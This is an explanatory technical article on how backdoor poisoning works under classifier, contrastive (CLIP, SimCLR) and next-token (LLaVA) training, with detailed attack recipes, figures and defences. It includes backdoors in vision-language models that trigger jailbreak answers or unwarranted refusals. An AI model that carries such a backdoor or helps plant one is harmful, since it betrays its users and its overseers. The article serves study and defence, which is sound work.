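# Backdoor attacks under supervised, contrastive and autoregressive training: how the poisoning objective changes

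## What a backdoor is, and the three losses it can be trained through

In a backdoor attack, an attacker manipulates a machine-learning model's training so that it learns an extra rule alongside its ordinary task. The rule is to give an output the attacker has chosen whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model performs as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

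Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of American street signs with a backdoor. It recognises signs almost as accurately as one trained on clean data, but it mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. A car that relied on it could drive through a junction without stopping. The researchers planted this behaviour by adding altered pictures with false labels, called poisoned samples, to the training set and then training the classifier as usual.

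Backdoors differ from two related attacks, adversarial examples and targeted poisoning. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that fools a model nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to search for a change that works. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and has the model trained to respond to it. In targeted poisoning, which *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) covers alongside backdoors, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model gets one particular input wrong, and adds no trigger at test time.

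Training is expensive, which gives attackers an opportunity. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Backdoor Learning* that users save money by taking datasets from the internet, renting a cloud platform for training, or downloading a finished model, and give up some control each time. Early attacks targeted classifiers trained with labels. Later ones targeted models that have no labels to falsify, such as CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in sentences. In each case, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, determines what an attacker can specify.

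### How researchers measure a backdoor

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and a higher rate takes more effort and is easier to detect by inspection. If an attacker alters 100 of the 10,000 photographs in a traffic sign dataset, the poisoning rate is 1%. If the trained classifier then labels 950 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limits, the ASR is 95%.

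*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) computes ASR only over inputs whose true class is not the target. If target-class inputs were included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

The poisoning rate can also be misleading. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also defines a class poisoning ratio, the fraction of one class that is poisoned. The difference matters most for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned samples' labels look correct to a person, so the altered images usually come from the target class. If that class makes up a tenth of the data, a poisoning rate of 1% means one in ten of its images carries the trigger.

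For models that write text, researchers have to define "success" before they can measure it. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, scores five goals, including an unwarranted refusal and a jailbreak (an answer to a request that the model should decline). Before any poisoned fine-tuning, the model scores 35.6 on the jailbreak goal and 0.0 on the other four. An ASR of 40% would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor for jailbreaks but strong evidence for refusals.

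### The shared template

Write α for the poisoning rate, f_θ for a model with adjustable weights θ, and ℓ for the loss on one sample. A clean sample is an input x with its correct target y. A poisoned sample is an input x′ containing the trigger, with a target y′ that serves the attacker. Training on the mixed dataset minimises

L(θ) = (1 − α) · average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean samples + α · average of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y′) over poisoned samples.

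This is ordinary training. When a fraction α of the samples is poisoned, the average loss over the dataset splits into these two parts, so a victim who runs the usual code minimises the attacker's objective without knowing it.

A term with a weight of 0.01 can still train the backdoor because the two terms hardly compete. The inputs in the second term contain a pattern that the inputs in the first lack, and a large enough network can fit both. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, model the poisoned dataset as draws from a mixture, with probability 1 − α from the clean distribution and probability α from the triggered one. They define an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error on clean inputs and its error on triggered inputs both stay of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. For a constant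 trigger added to the input of a two-class problem, they show that the outcome depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The best direction is the one along which clean data thin out fastest, because triggered inputs then land where few clean samples conflict with them. They derive similar results for generative models.

The template can describe other kinds of training because it doesn't specify ℓ or y. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the same template for supervised, contrastive and autoregressive training, changing only what those two symbols stand for.

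### Three losses

**Cross-entropy over fixed classes.** A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K scores z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the correct class y receives:

ℓ(x, y) = −log [ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) ].

The loss is near zero when the model assigns nearly all its probability to y. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. The classes are fixed before training starts, so the attacker's target must be one of them.

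**The symmetric contrastive loss of CLIP.** Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images with their captions. It consists of two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, or embedding. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs. Let u_i be the embedding of image i and v_j the embedding of caption j, both scaled to length one, and let

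s_ij = (u_i · v_j) / τ,

where the dot product is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how sharply the softmax separates them. The N × N table of scores has the N true pairs on its diagonal and N² − N wrong pairings everywhere else. The loss is

L_CLIP = −(1/2N) · Σ_i { log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ] + log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ] }.

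The first logarithm concerns picking the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the second concerns picking the right image for caption i. Both are cross-entropy again. In Radford and colleagues' pseudocode, the "labels" are the row numbers, 0 to n − 1, so the correct class for the fifth image is the fifth caption, and the classes change with every batch. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so a model that gave every candidate equal probability would have a loss of about 10.4.

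Contrastive training also works without captions. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) write out the loss for SimCLR, an image-only method. The matching items are two randomly altered copies of one picture, and the non-matching items are copies of other pictures. This loss is also a log-softmax. Some methods that compare samples don't have this form. As Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) note in a short review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, BYOL pulls matching views together without using explicit non-matching ones, so it has no list of wrong answers.

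CLIP fits the shared template only loosely. A classifier's loss on a clean sample does not depend on the other samples in the batch, so the total loss splits exactly into clean and poisoned parts. In CLIP, every poisoned caption in a batch also appears in the denominator of the loss for every clean image. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 32,768 pairs contains about three poisoned pairs on average, and each counts as a wrong match for the other two, even if all three have the same target. The poisoned pairs therefore work slightly against one another, which does not happen with a labelled dataset.

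**The next-token loss.** A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each from those before it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, train on an image v, an instruction q and a desired response made of tokens a_1, …, a_L. The loss is

ℓ = −Σ_i log p_θ(a_i | v, q, a_1, …, a_{i−1}), with i running from 1 to L,

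and each p_θ is a softmax over the whole vocabulary. The instruction and the image are conditions and add no terms of their own. Only the response counts, along with the marker that ends it, since the model also has to learn where to stop. In a conversation of several turns, the earlier questions and answers join the conditions.

A twenty-token response is thus twenty classification problems in a row, and during training the model sees the correct preceding tokens for each one. If the attacker wants one fixed sentence, the trigger should matter most where that sentence departs from the honest answer. After the first few words, the model can largely predict the rest from the preceding text, without relying on the trigger.

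All three losses are the negative log of a softmax, and they differ in what the denominator sums over: a fixed list of labels in supervised training, the items in the batch in contrastive training, or the vocabulary, given the preceding text, in autoregressive training. An attacker who poisons a classifier chooses a target label from the list. CLIP's training has no such list, so the attacker can only pair a triggered image with a chosen caption. An attacker who poisons LLaVA can choose any text as the target.

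In the *Lie Detector* paper, Wang and colleagues use the confusing term "reconstruction target" for y in the LLaVA case. The model reconstructs the text of the response, token by token. Its loss does not compare pixels, unlike the loss of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

### How LLaVA is put together

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) combines parts that had already been trained in different ways. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch. A projector converts each of these into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model, which in the original LLaVA was an open chat model named Vicuna, takes the converted vectors together with the words of the instruction and writes the response.

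In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W. Liu and colleagues write H = W · Z, where Z holds the image features and H the resulting "visual tokens". LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and switched to a CLIP encoder for 336 × 336 pixel images. LLaVA-1.5 remains a common test bed. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses it and gives the projector's input dimension as 1,024 and its output dimension as 4,096.

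Training has two stages, both using the next-token loss. In the first, the model learns to produce a picture's caption when given the picture and a request to describe it briefly. Liu and colleagues adjusted only W in this stage, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with desired responses. They had 158,000 examples for this stage, and a text-only GPT-4 wrote many of the responses from captions and lists of object positions. LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 samples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second, according to the recipe in *MobileCLIP2* (2025).

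| Part of LLaVA-1.5 | Loss behind its weights | Caption stage | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder | contrastive, on image-caption pairs | frozen | frozen |
| Projector | next-token, on responses about images | trained | trained |
| Language model | next-token, first on text alone and then on responses about images | frozen | trained |

In the caption stage, the error signal still passes back through the frozen language model to the projector, but it doesn't change the language model's weights. The image encoder keeps the weights it learned under CLIP's contrastive loss through both stages, so poisoned instruction data cannot change the features it extracts from an image. If the features of a triggered image barely differ from those of a clean one, the projector and the language model have little to learn from. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) identifies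 this as an obstacle to planting ordinary image triggers through instruction data, and presents an attack designed to overcome it.

*BackdoorVLM* calls freezing the image encoder common practice in visual instruction tuning and does the same in its own experiments. Some set-ups freeze more of the model. The defence in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) trains only the adapter between the image encoder and the language model, and the layers that convert words to and from vectors. Newer LLaVA models train the image encoder as well. According to *TABED* (2026), LLaVA-OneVision trains it at one-fifth of the language model's learning rate. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) trains every part after the caption stage, and replaces the CLIP encoder with one trained under a loss that sorts image regions into clusters. Findings that depend on a frozen CLIP encoder therefore apply to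 LLaVA-1.5 and its many relatives, but may not carry over to these newer models.

### Three attackers

Some attackers can only add data to the training set. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes the weakest such attacker, who adds a few samples without knowing the architecture, the rest of the data or the resulting weights. Other papers assume a stronger attacker. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, the attacker may control up to half of the dataset and knows the training algorithm and the likely defences. Attackers may or may not also control the labels. If the victim does the labelling, they can only use a clean-label attack.

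The defender is in the strongest position against this attacker because they can inspect the data, the training and the finished model. That advantage shrinks when the dataset is too large for anyone to read, as CLIP's 400 million pairs were.

**The attacker may be the provider that runs the training.** Gu and colleagues call this the outsourced training attack. The user sends the provider a network design and a dataset, gets trained weights back, and checks their accuracy on examples the provider has never seen. The provider can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand, as long as the architecture matches what the user ordered.

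In their survey, Li and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the error on clean samples, plus λ_1 times the error on triggered samples, plus λ_2 times a penalty for visible poison. In a basic data-poisoning attack, λ_1 is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, α/(1 − α), where α is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, it is 1/99. An attacker who runs the training can set λ_1 to any value and can also add new terms to the loss. For example, Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, proposes a term that steers a language model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs the words of its input, towards the trigger. Such an attacker need not have the original training data. TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks on vision-language models from the same dissertation, work without it.

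A user in this position cannot clean the training set, because the provider never shares the poisoned version. The user can only examine the returned model, repair it by further training on a small trusted dataset, or screen its inputs.

The attacker may also be **someone who publishes a pre-trained encoder**, which the victim downloads and builds on. This attacker can shape the weights as freely as the previous one but, unlike the other two, doesn't know the victim's eventual task. Gu and colleagues noted that the adapted model may have a different number of classes. A published encoder may have no classes at all, in which case the attacker has no label to target and can only control where triggered inputs land among the embeddings. The victim can test the encoder on their own task, but will find nothing wrong if the attack was done well.

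LLaVA's design suits an attacker who publishes a backdoored encoder. LLaVA uses a public CLIP encoder and keeps it frozen, so anyone who follows the same recipe with a different downloaded encoder also leaves its weights unchanged. Any backdoor in those weights remains after instruction tuning, even if the tuning data is clean.

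## Poisoning a labelled image classifier: BadNets and its successors

The simplest supervised attack needs only a trigger and a false label. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels, and added them to the dataset. For some of the attacks on digit classifiers, they also had to adjust settings such as the step size to get training to converge.

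### BadNets on digits and street signs

Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network label one digit as another. In every case, at least 99.9% of triggered digits received the attacker's label, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger made the network add one to each digit's label, so that it labelled a 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, although the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger.

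For the street signs, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 American images in three broad classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified stop signs with these triggers as speed limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Accuracy fell more on clean images of the target class in the bomb case, from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

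The backdoor partly survived retraining on another country's traffic signs. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. Gu and colleagues had also found groups of neurons in the American network that fired only when the trigger was present. Multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20 before the retraining cut accuracy to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The attacker could make the Swedish network misclassify signs but did not choose which Swedish sign it predicted.

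On MNIST the attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, but Gu and colleagues didn't look hard for the minimum. Others found that much lower rates were enough. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. It worked with 75 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.15%. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on the same dataset, and four reached an ASR of nearly 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

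### Why the network learns the trigger first

Take a classifier with three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and a triggered stop sign that the attacker has labelled "speed limit". Suppose the network currently gives the three classes probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The loss on this image is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score z_k, also called a logit, is

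∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − y_k,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradients are therefore +0.90 for stop, −0.95 for speed limit and +0.05 for warning. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the speed limit score and lowers the other two. If a step of size 1 acted on the scores directly, the probability of "speed limit" would go from 5% to about 24%.

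For a clean stop sign, where the network already assigns 95% probability to the correct label, the loss is 0.05 and the gradient on the correct score is −0.05, a nineteenth the size of the gradient for the mislabelled sign. Images that the network classifies well barely change it, which is one reason a few mislabelled images can have so much influence.

The network attaches the new label to the trigger, and not to something else in the picture, because the trigger contributes the same features to every poisoned image. In the last layer, each score is the dot product of a weight vector and the image's feature vector, so the gradient on the weights is (p_k − y_k) times the feature vector. That vector can be split into a part due to the trigger and a part due to everything else. If p_k − y_k has magnitude 0.95 on each of 100 poisoned images, the trigger's contributions add up to 95 times the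 trigger part. The other parts vary between images. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about ten times as large as a single one.

When the poisoned images all show the same object, such as a stop sign, training on them also strengthens the weights linking stop-sign features to the attacker's label. The correctly labelled stop signs in the dataset counteract this change. No clean image contains the trigger, so nothing counteracts the change to the trigger's weights. This explanation is simplified, because a real network is learning its features at the same time, but the same reasoning applies to the earlier layers.

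### Blended triggers

A patch in the corner is easy for a person to spot. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* introduced triggers that are harder to notice, among them the blended trigger, which mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. For an image x and a trigger picture k of the same size, the poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · k,

with m small. At m = 0.1, each pixel keeps nine-tenths of its original value. The label is still false and the loss works exactly as before.

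*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* attacks face recognition systems. Adding about 50 poisoned samples to a training set of around 600,000, a poisoning rate of less than 0.01%, gave an ASR above 90%. A trigger can also be a physical object. Anyone who put on a particular pair of reading glasses could pass as the target person, while a different pair had no effect.

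### Clean-label attacks

A picture of a frog labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks it, however faint the trigger is. To show how easily a defender could find such images, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of every image in a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned samples. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and a person could see at once that they were mislabelled.

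The obvious answer, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, mostly fails. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. If the network can already tell that a picture shows a bird, the loss is near zero, which leaves little gradient for learning the trigger.

Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger, while keeping them recognisable to a person. One method used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic images, to shift a picture slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, small changes computed to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. Both methods made the object's features unreliable, so the trigger became the easiest way to predict the label.

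Adversarial perturbations worked better than generated images, with an ASR above 50% for half of the classes when 75 images were poisoned. Turner and colleagues suspect that the generated images were too blurry. A network can learn to use the trigger when an image has no other clear features, and still ignore it on a sharp photograph of something else. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when other features point to a different class, as it must when the attacker uses it. Their measurements during training support the general explanation. The loss on the poisoned images was similar to or lower than the loss on clean ones, but it stayed high throughout training when they removed the trigger from the same images.

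They also made the trigger less visible, and repeated it in all four corners of the image so that cropping and flipping during training would not remove it. This version needed about 300 poisoned images. At test time, the attacker could show the full-strength trigger, which raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger's ASR was above 20%.

An attacker who cannot change labels can only teach the model to associate the trigger with one particular class. In the digit experiment, a single trigger moved every class to the next one. That is impossible with correct labels, because a trigger stamped on images of every class would no longer predict any label. The attacker also needs pictures of the target class and, for the perturbations, a trained model. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states in its review of earlier work that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning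 rate and still succeed less often.

*Narcissus* (2022) is an important exception. It optimises the trigger itself so that a network already responds to the pattern as evidence for the target class. The attacker needs only some representative examples of that class and poisons 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

### Defences that use the training data

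Training on false labels tends to leave traces. The loss on poisoned samples drops early in training, and their features form a separate cluster. In the trained model, adding a small pattern to any image changes the prediction to one class, and predictions on triggered images stay the same even when the images are heavily altered. A defender who has the dataset can look for the early drop in loss and the separate cluster.

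Anti-Backdoor Learning is a defence based on the training loss. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. For six of them, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on clean images fell steadily. Deleting low-loss images early in training doesn't work well, because some poisoned images still have a high loss, and for some attacks a few dozen remaining poisoned images can be enough to create the backdoor. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too.

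The method widens the gap before using it. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it trains on

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5,

where ℓ is the loss on one sample. Above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label, so clean images hover around that level. According to Li and colleagues, the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it breaks through the barrier. At the end of this stage, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

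In the remaining epochs, the method minimises the average loss on the other 99% of images minus the average loss on the images set aside, so the network unlearns the labels of the suspicious images. With a 10% poisoning rate, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned images remain in the 99% and continue to reinforce the backdoor. But because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one target, breaking the link between them on a small sample weakens it for the rest.

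Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7%, with clean accuracy of 84.8%. At a poisoning rate of 50%, it still reduced the ASR to between 5% and 27% in four attacks. The blended trigger was among the harder ones to defend against, with an ASR of 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on a German traffic-sign dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that a trigger mixed into the background resembles patterns found in clean photographs.

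**Activation clustering** looks at features instead. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network reaches the same label by different routes. It calls a clean speed limit sign a speed limit because of what is printed on it, but calls a triggered stop sign one because it sees a stop sign with a sticker. The procedure is as follows:

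1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Pass every training image through it and record the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the images of one class at a time and compress their outputs to ten dimensions.
4. Split them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, but assigns poisoned images to the class they came from. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less compute. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison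 split 85 to 15.

When a tenth of the MNIST data was poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. Chen and colleagues repaired the model by giving the poisoned images their correct labels and continuing training, which took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

These results depend on the poisoned images coming from a different class, which the network has to keep distinct from the target class. Clean-label poison comes from the target class. When Li and colleagues compared methods for isolating poison, activation clustering did well on BadNets and one other patch attack but poorly on four attacks with triggers that cover the whole image, two of which were clean-label. Some very small triggers are also difficult. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible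 Defences* reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves no clear separation.

Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive backdoors and found that the early fall in loss and the separate cluster appeared only under supervised training.

### Defences for someone who has only the model

A user without the poisoned data can still search the finished model for a shortcut. This is called trigger inversion, and the best-known version is by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class t, the defender looks for a mask M and a pattern Δ that turn clean images of other classes into t. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the altered image is

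x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ.

The search minimises the cross-entropy loss for label t on these altered images, plus a constant times the sum of the mask's values, which favours small masks. If t is an ordinary class, the pattern has to cover much of the picture before the network classifies the images as t, but a few pixels are enough if t is the target of a patch attack.

The defender then compares the mask sizes across classes. Suppose nine of ten classes need masks of around 100 pixels, typically differing from the median by 15 pixels, and the tenth needs a mask of only 10 pixels. *Neural Cleanse* divides each class's distance from the median by 1.48 times the typical difference, and treats a value above 2 as suspicious. The tenth class scores about 4. The defender can then stamp the recovered pattern on clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the model further on them, which teaches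 it to ignore the trigger.

The preference for small masks is also a weakness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that the method is less effective against large triggers, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon spread over the image. If the real trigger covers every pixel, the target class may not stand out.

STRIP examines inputs as they arrive and doesn't depend on the trigger's size. It makes many copies of an incoming image, blends each with a different clean picture, and gives the blends to the model. Blending disturbs the predictions for a clean image, but a strong trigger keeps them on the target class. STRIP measures the predictions' randomness as entropy, which is low when the model confidently repeats one answer, and flags any input whose entropy falls below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold with clean images, for instance so that STRIP wrongly rejects 1% of them.

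Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier. They poisoned 600 of its 50,000 training images so that it labels any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predictions varied widely, but when the 8 had the square, the prediction was always 7. They report that, across three datasets, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs escaped detection at a 1% false rejection rate. The method depends on the trigger working on almost any image. An attacker can train a trigger that works only on images of one class, and blending a different object into such an image may stop the trigger from working.

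Fine-pruning builds on Gu and colleagues' discovery of neurons that fire only for the trigger. The defender runs trusted images through the model and deletes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, one by one, until clean accuracy begins to drop. The defender then trains the remaining network on the trusted images. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), this reduced the success rate of an untargeted attack on traffic signs from 99% to 29%. When the attacker expected pruning and trained the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use, fine-pruning reduced the success rate from 90% to 37%.

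Fine-pruning did much worse in later tests. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 75.1% across the attacks, and it had almost no effect on BadNets, whose ASR was still 99.98%. The backdoor evidently isn't always in neurons that a defender can remove without reducing accuracy on clean images.

### Attacks that leave fainter traces

Detection can fail even when the training data is labelled. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven existing detectors, including activation clustering, Anti-Backdoor Learning and STRIP, all failed on the strongest clean-label attack, which adds imperceptible noise to a few training images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also counts clean-label poison among the most troublesome threats, because the altered images are close to legitimate ones.

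The most useful recent comparison is in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), by Xu, Yang and colleagues. They tested eight earlier defences and their own, CGD, against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the attacks. The DBD defence first trains an encoder on the images without their labels, so that false labels cannot tie the trigger to a class.

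| Attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | DBD | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch and label | 93.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Blended | faint overlay and label | 99.8% | 4.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | slight warping and label | 96.9% | 81.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | image only | 98.4% | 5.2% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| FLIP | label only | 99.2% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

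Anti-Backdoor Learning still works well against the older attacks, including clean-label ones, but fails against WaNet and FLIP, which alters only the training labels. DBD works against both but fails against Turner and colleagues' attack, which has no false labels to discard. A defender would therefore have to know the attack to choose the right defence. Over all eleven attacks, the average ASR was 43.7% with Anti-Backdoor Learning and 42.7% with DBD, and the lowest average among the eight earlier defences was 20.3%.

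CGD uses a public CLIP model to score how well each label fits its image, which exposes false labels, and checks which images the suspect network has already learned by the fifth epoch, which exposes clean-label triggers. It then retrains the network on the images that pass both tests and makes it unlearn the labels of the suspicious ones, with CLIP's predictions as a guide. The average attack success rate was 0.2%.

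Xu and colleagues tested whether CGD still works when CLIP is poor at the task or is itself poisoned. With a CLIP model that was only 7.5% accurate, the ASR was still 0.7%, and a backdoor in CLIP did not transfer to the repaired classifier. Their eleven attacks did not include Narcissus, whose poisoned images have correct labels. CLIP would find no mismatch between image and label, so CGD would have to rely on the early fall in loss alone.

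## Poisoning unlabelled images: contrastive training and masked reconstruction

A clean-label attack needs no false labels, but it still relies on the victim's correct ones, because the network learns to connect the trigger with the label "bird". An encoder trained on unlabelled images can't learn that connection, and the classifier that will use the encoder may not exist yet. The attacker can only alter images, but can still choose which ones carry the trigger.

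Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing which images to poison. Their attack, which later papers call SSLBackdoor, pastes a small coloured square only on images of one class, such as Rottweilers. The victim trains an encoder on all the images without labels, then trains a simple classifier on its embeddings using a few clean, labelled images. If the encoder places every image with the square near the Rottweilers, the classifier will label them all as Rottweilers.

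The attacker therefore controls where a triggered image falls in the embedding space, but the victim's own data determines which label that location gets. If the victim's task has no Rottweiler class, a triggered image gets the label of whichever class is nearest.

### SSLBackdoor

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They put a trigger, a 50 × 50 pixel square, at random positions on half the images of the target class, about 650 images, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They did this for ten pairs of target class and trigger. They then counted false positives, meaning triggered test images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. With 50 test images in each of the 99 other classes, the maximum is 4,950.

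| Training method | What the encoder learns to do | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | match two views of an image, separate it from others | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | match two views | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | match a view to another view and its nearest neighbours | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | work out the order of shuffled pieces | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | work out how far an image has been turned | 49 | 63 |

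Only the three methods that match views learned a strong backdoor, and their accuracy on clean images did not fall. Even for BYOL, the average number of false positives corresponds to an ASR of only 29%, and the count ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks. The attack also needed enough poisoned images. With MoCo v2, false positives rose to 1,683 at a poisoning rate of 1% and fell almost to the clean level at 0.05%.

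The attacker also has less precise control over the wrong prediction than with labels. Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler image in the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and the model mistook images with the trigger for several breeds of dog, most often Doberman, Staffordshire bull terrier, schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler. The trigger had moved the images' embeddings into the region for dogs in general rather than for one breed.

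When they instead put the trigger on a random 5% of the training images, accuracy on triggered images fell by only about five percentage points, because the trigger was not correlated with any particular class.

### How matching views ties the trigger to a class

SimCLR is the simplest method for following the attack step by step. It makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies, or views, of each image. For a view x and its partner x⁺, the loss is

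ℓ = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)) ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by the temperature, and the sum runs over views x⁻ of the other images in the batch. Training lowers the loss by making partners similar and everything else dissimilar.

Suppose 1% of the images are Rottweilers with a coloured square, or about five in a batch of 512. If both views of one of these images include the square, a feature that detects the square makes the views similar and separates them from roughly 507 other images. The encoder learns this feature easily because the square hardly varies. But the feature does not separate the image from the other four poisoned Rottweilers, so training also favours keeping features of the dog, and the resulting embedding encodes both the trigger and the dog.

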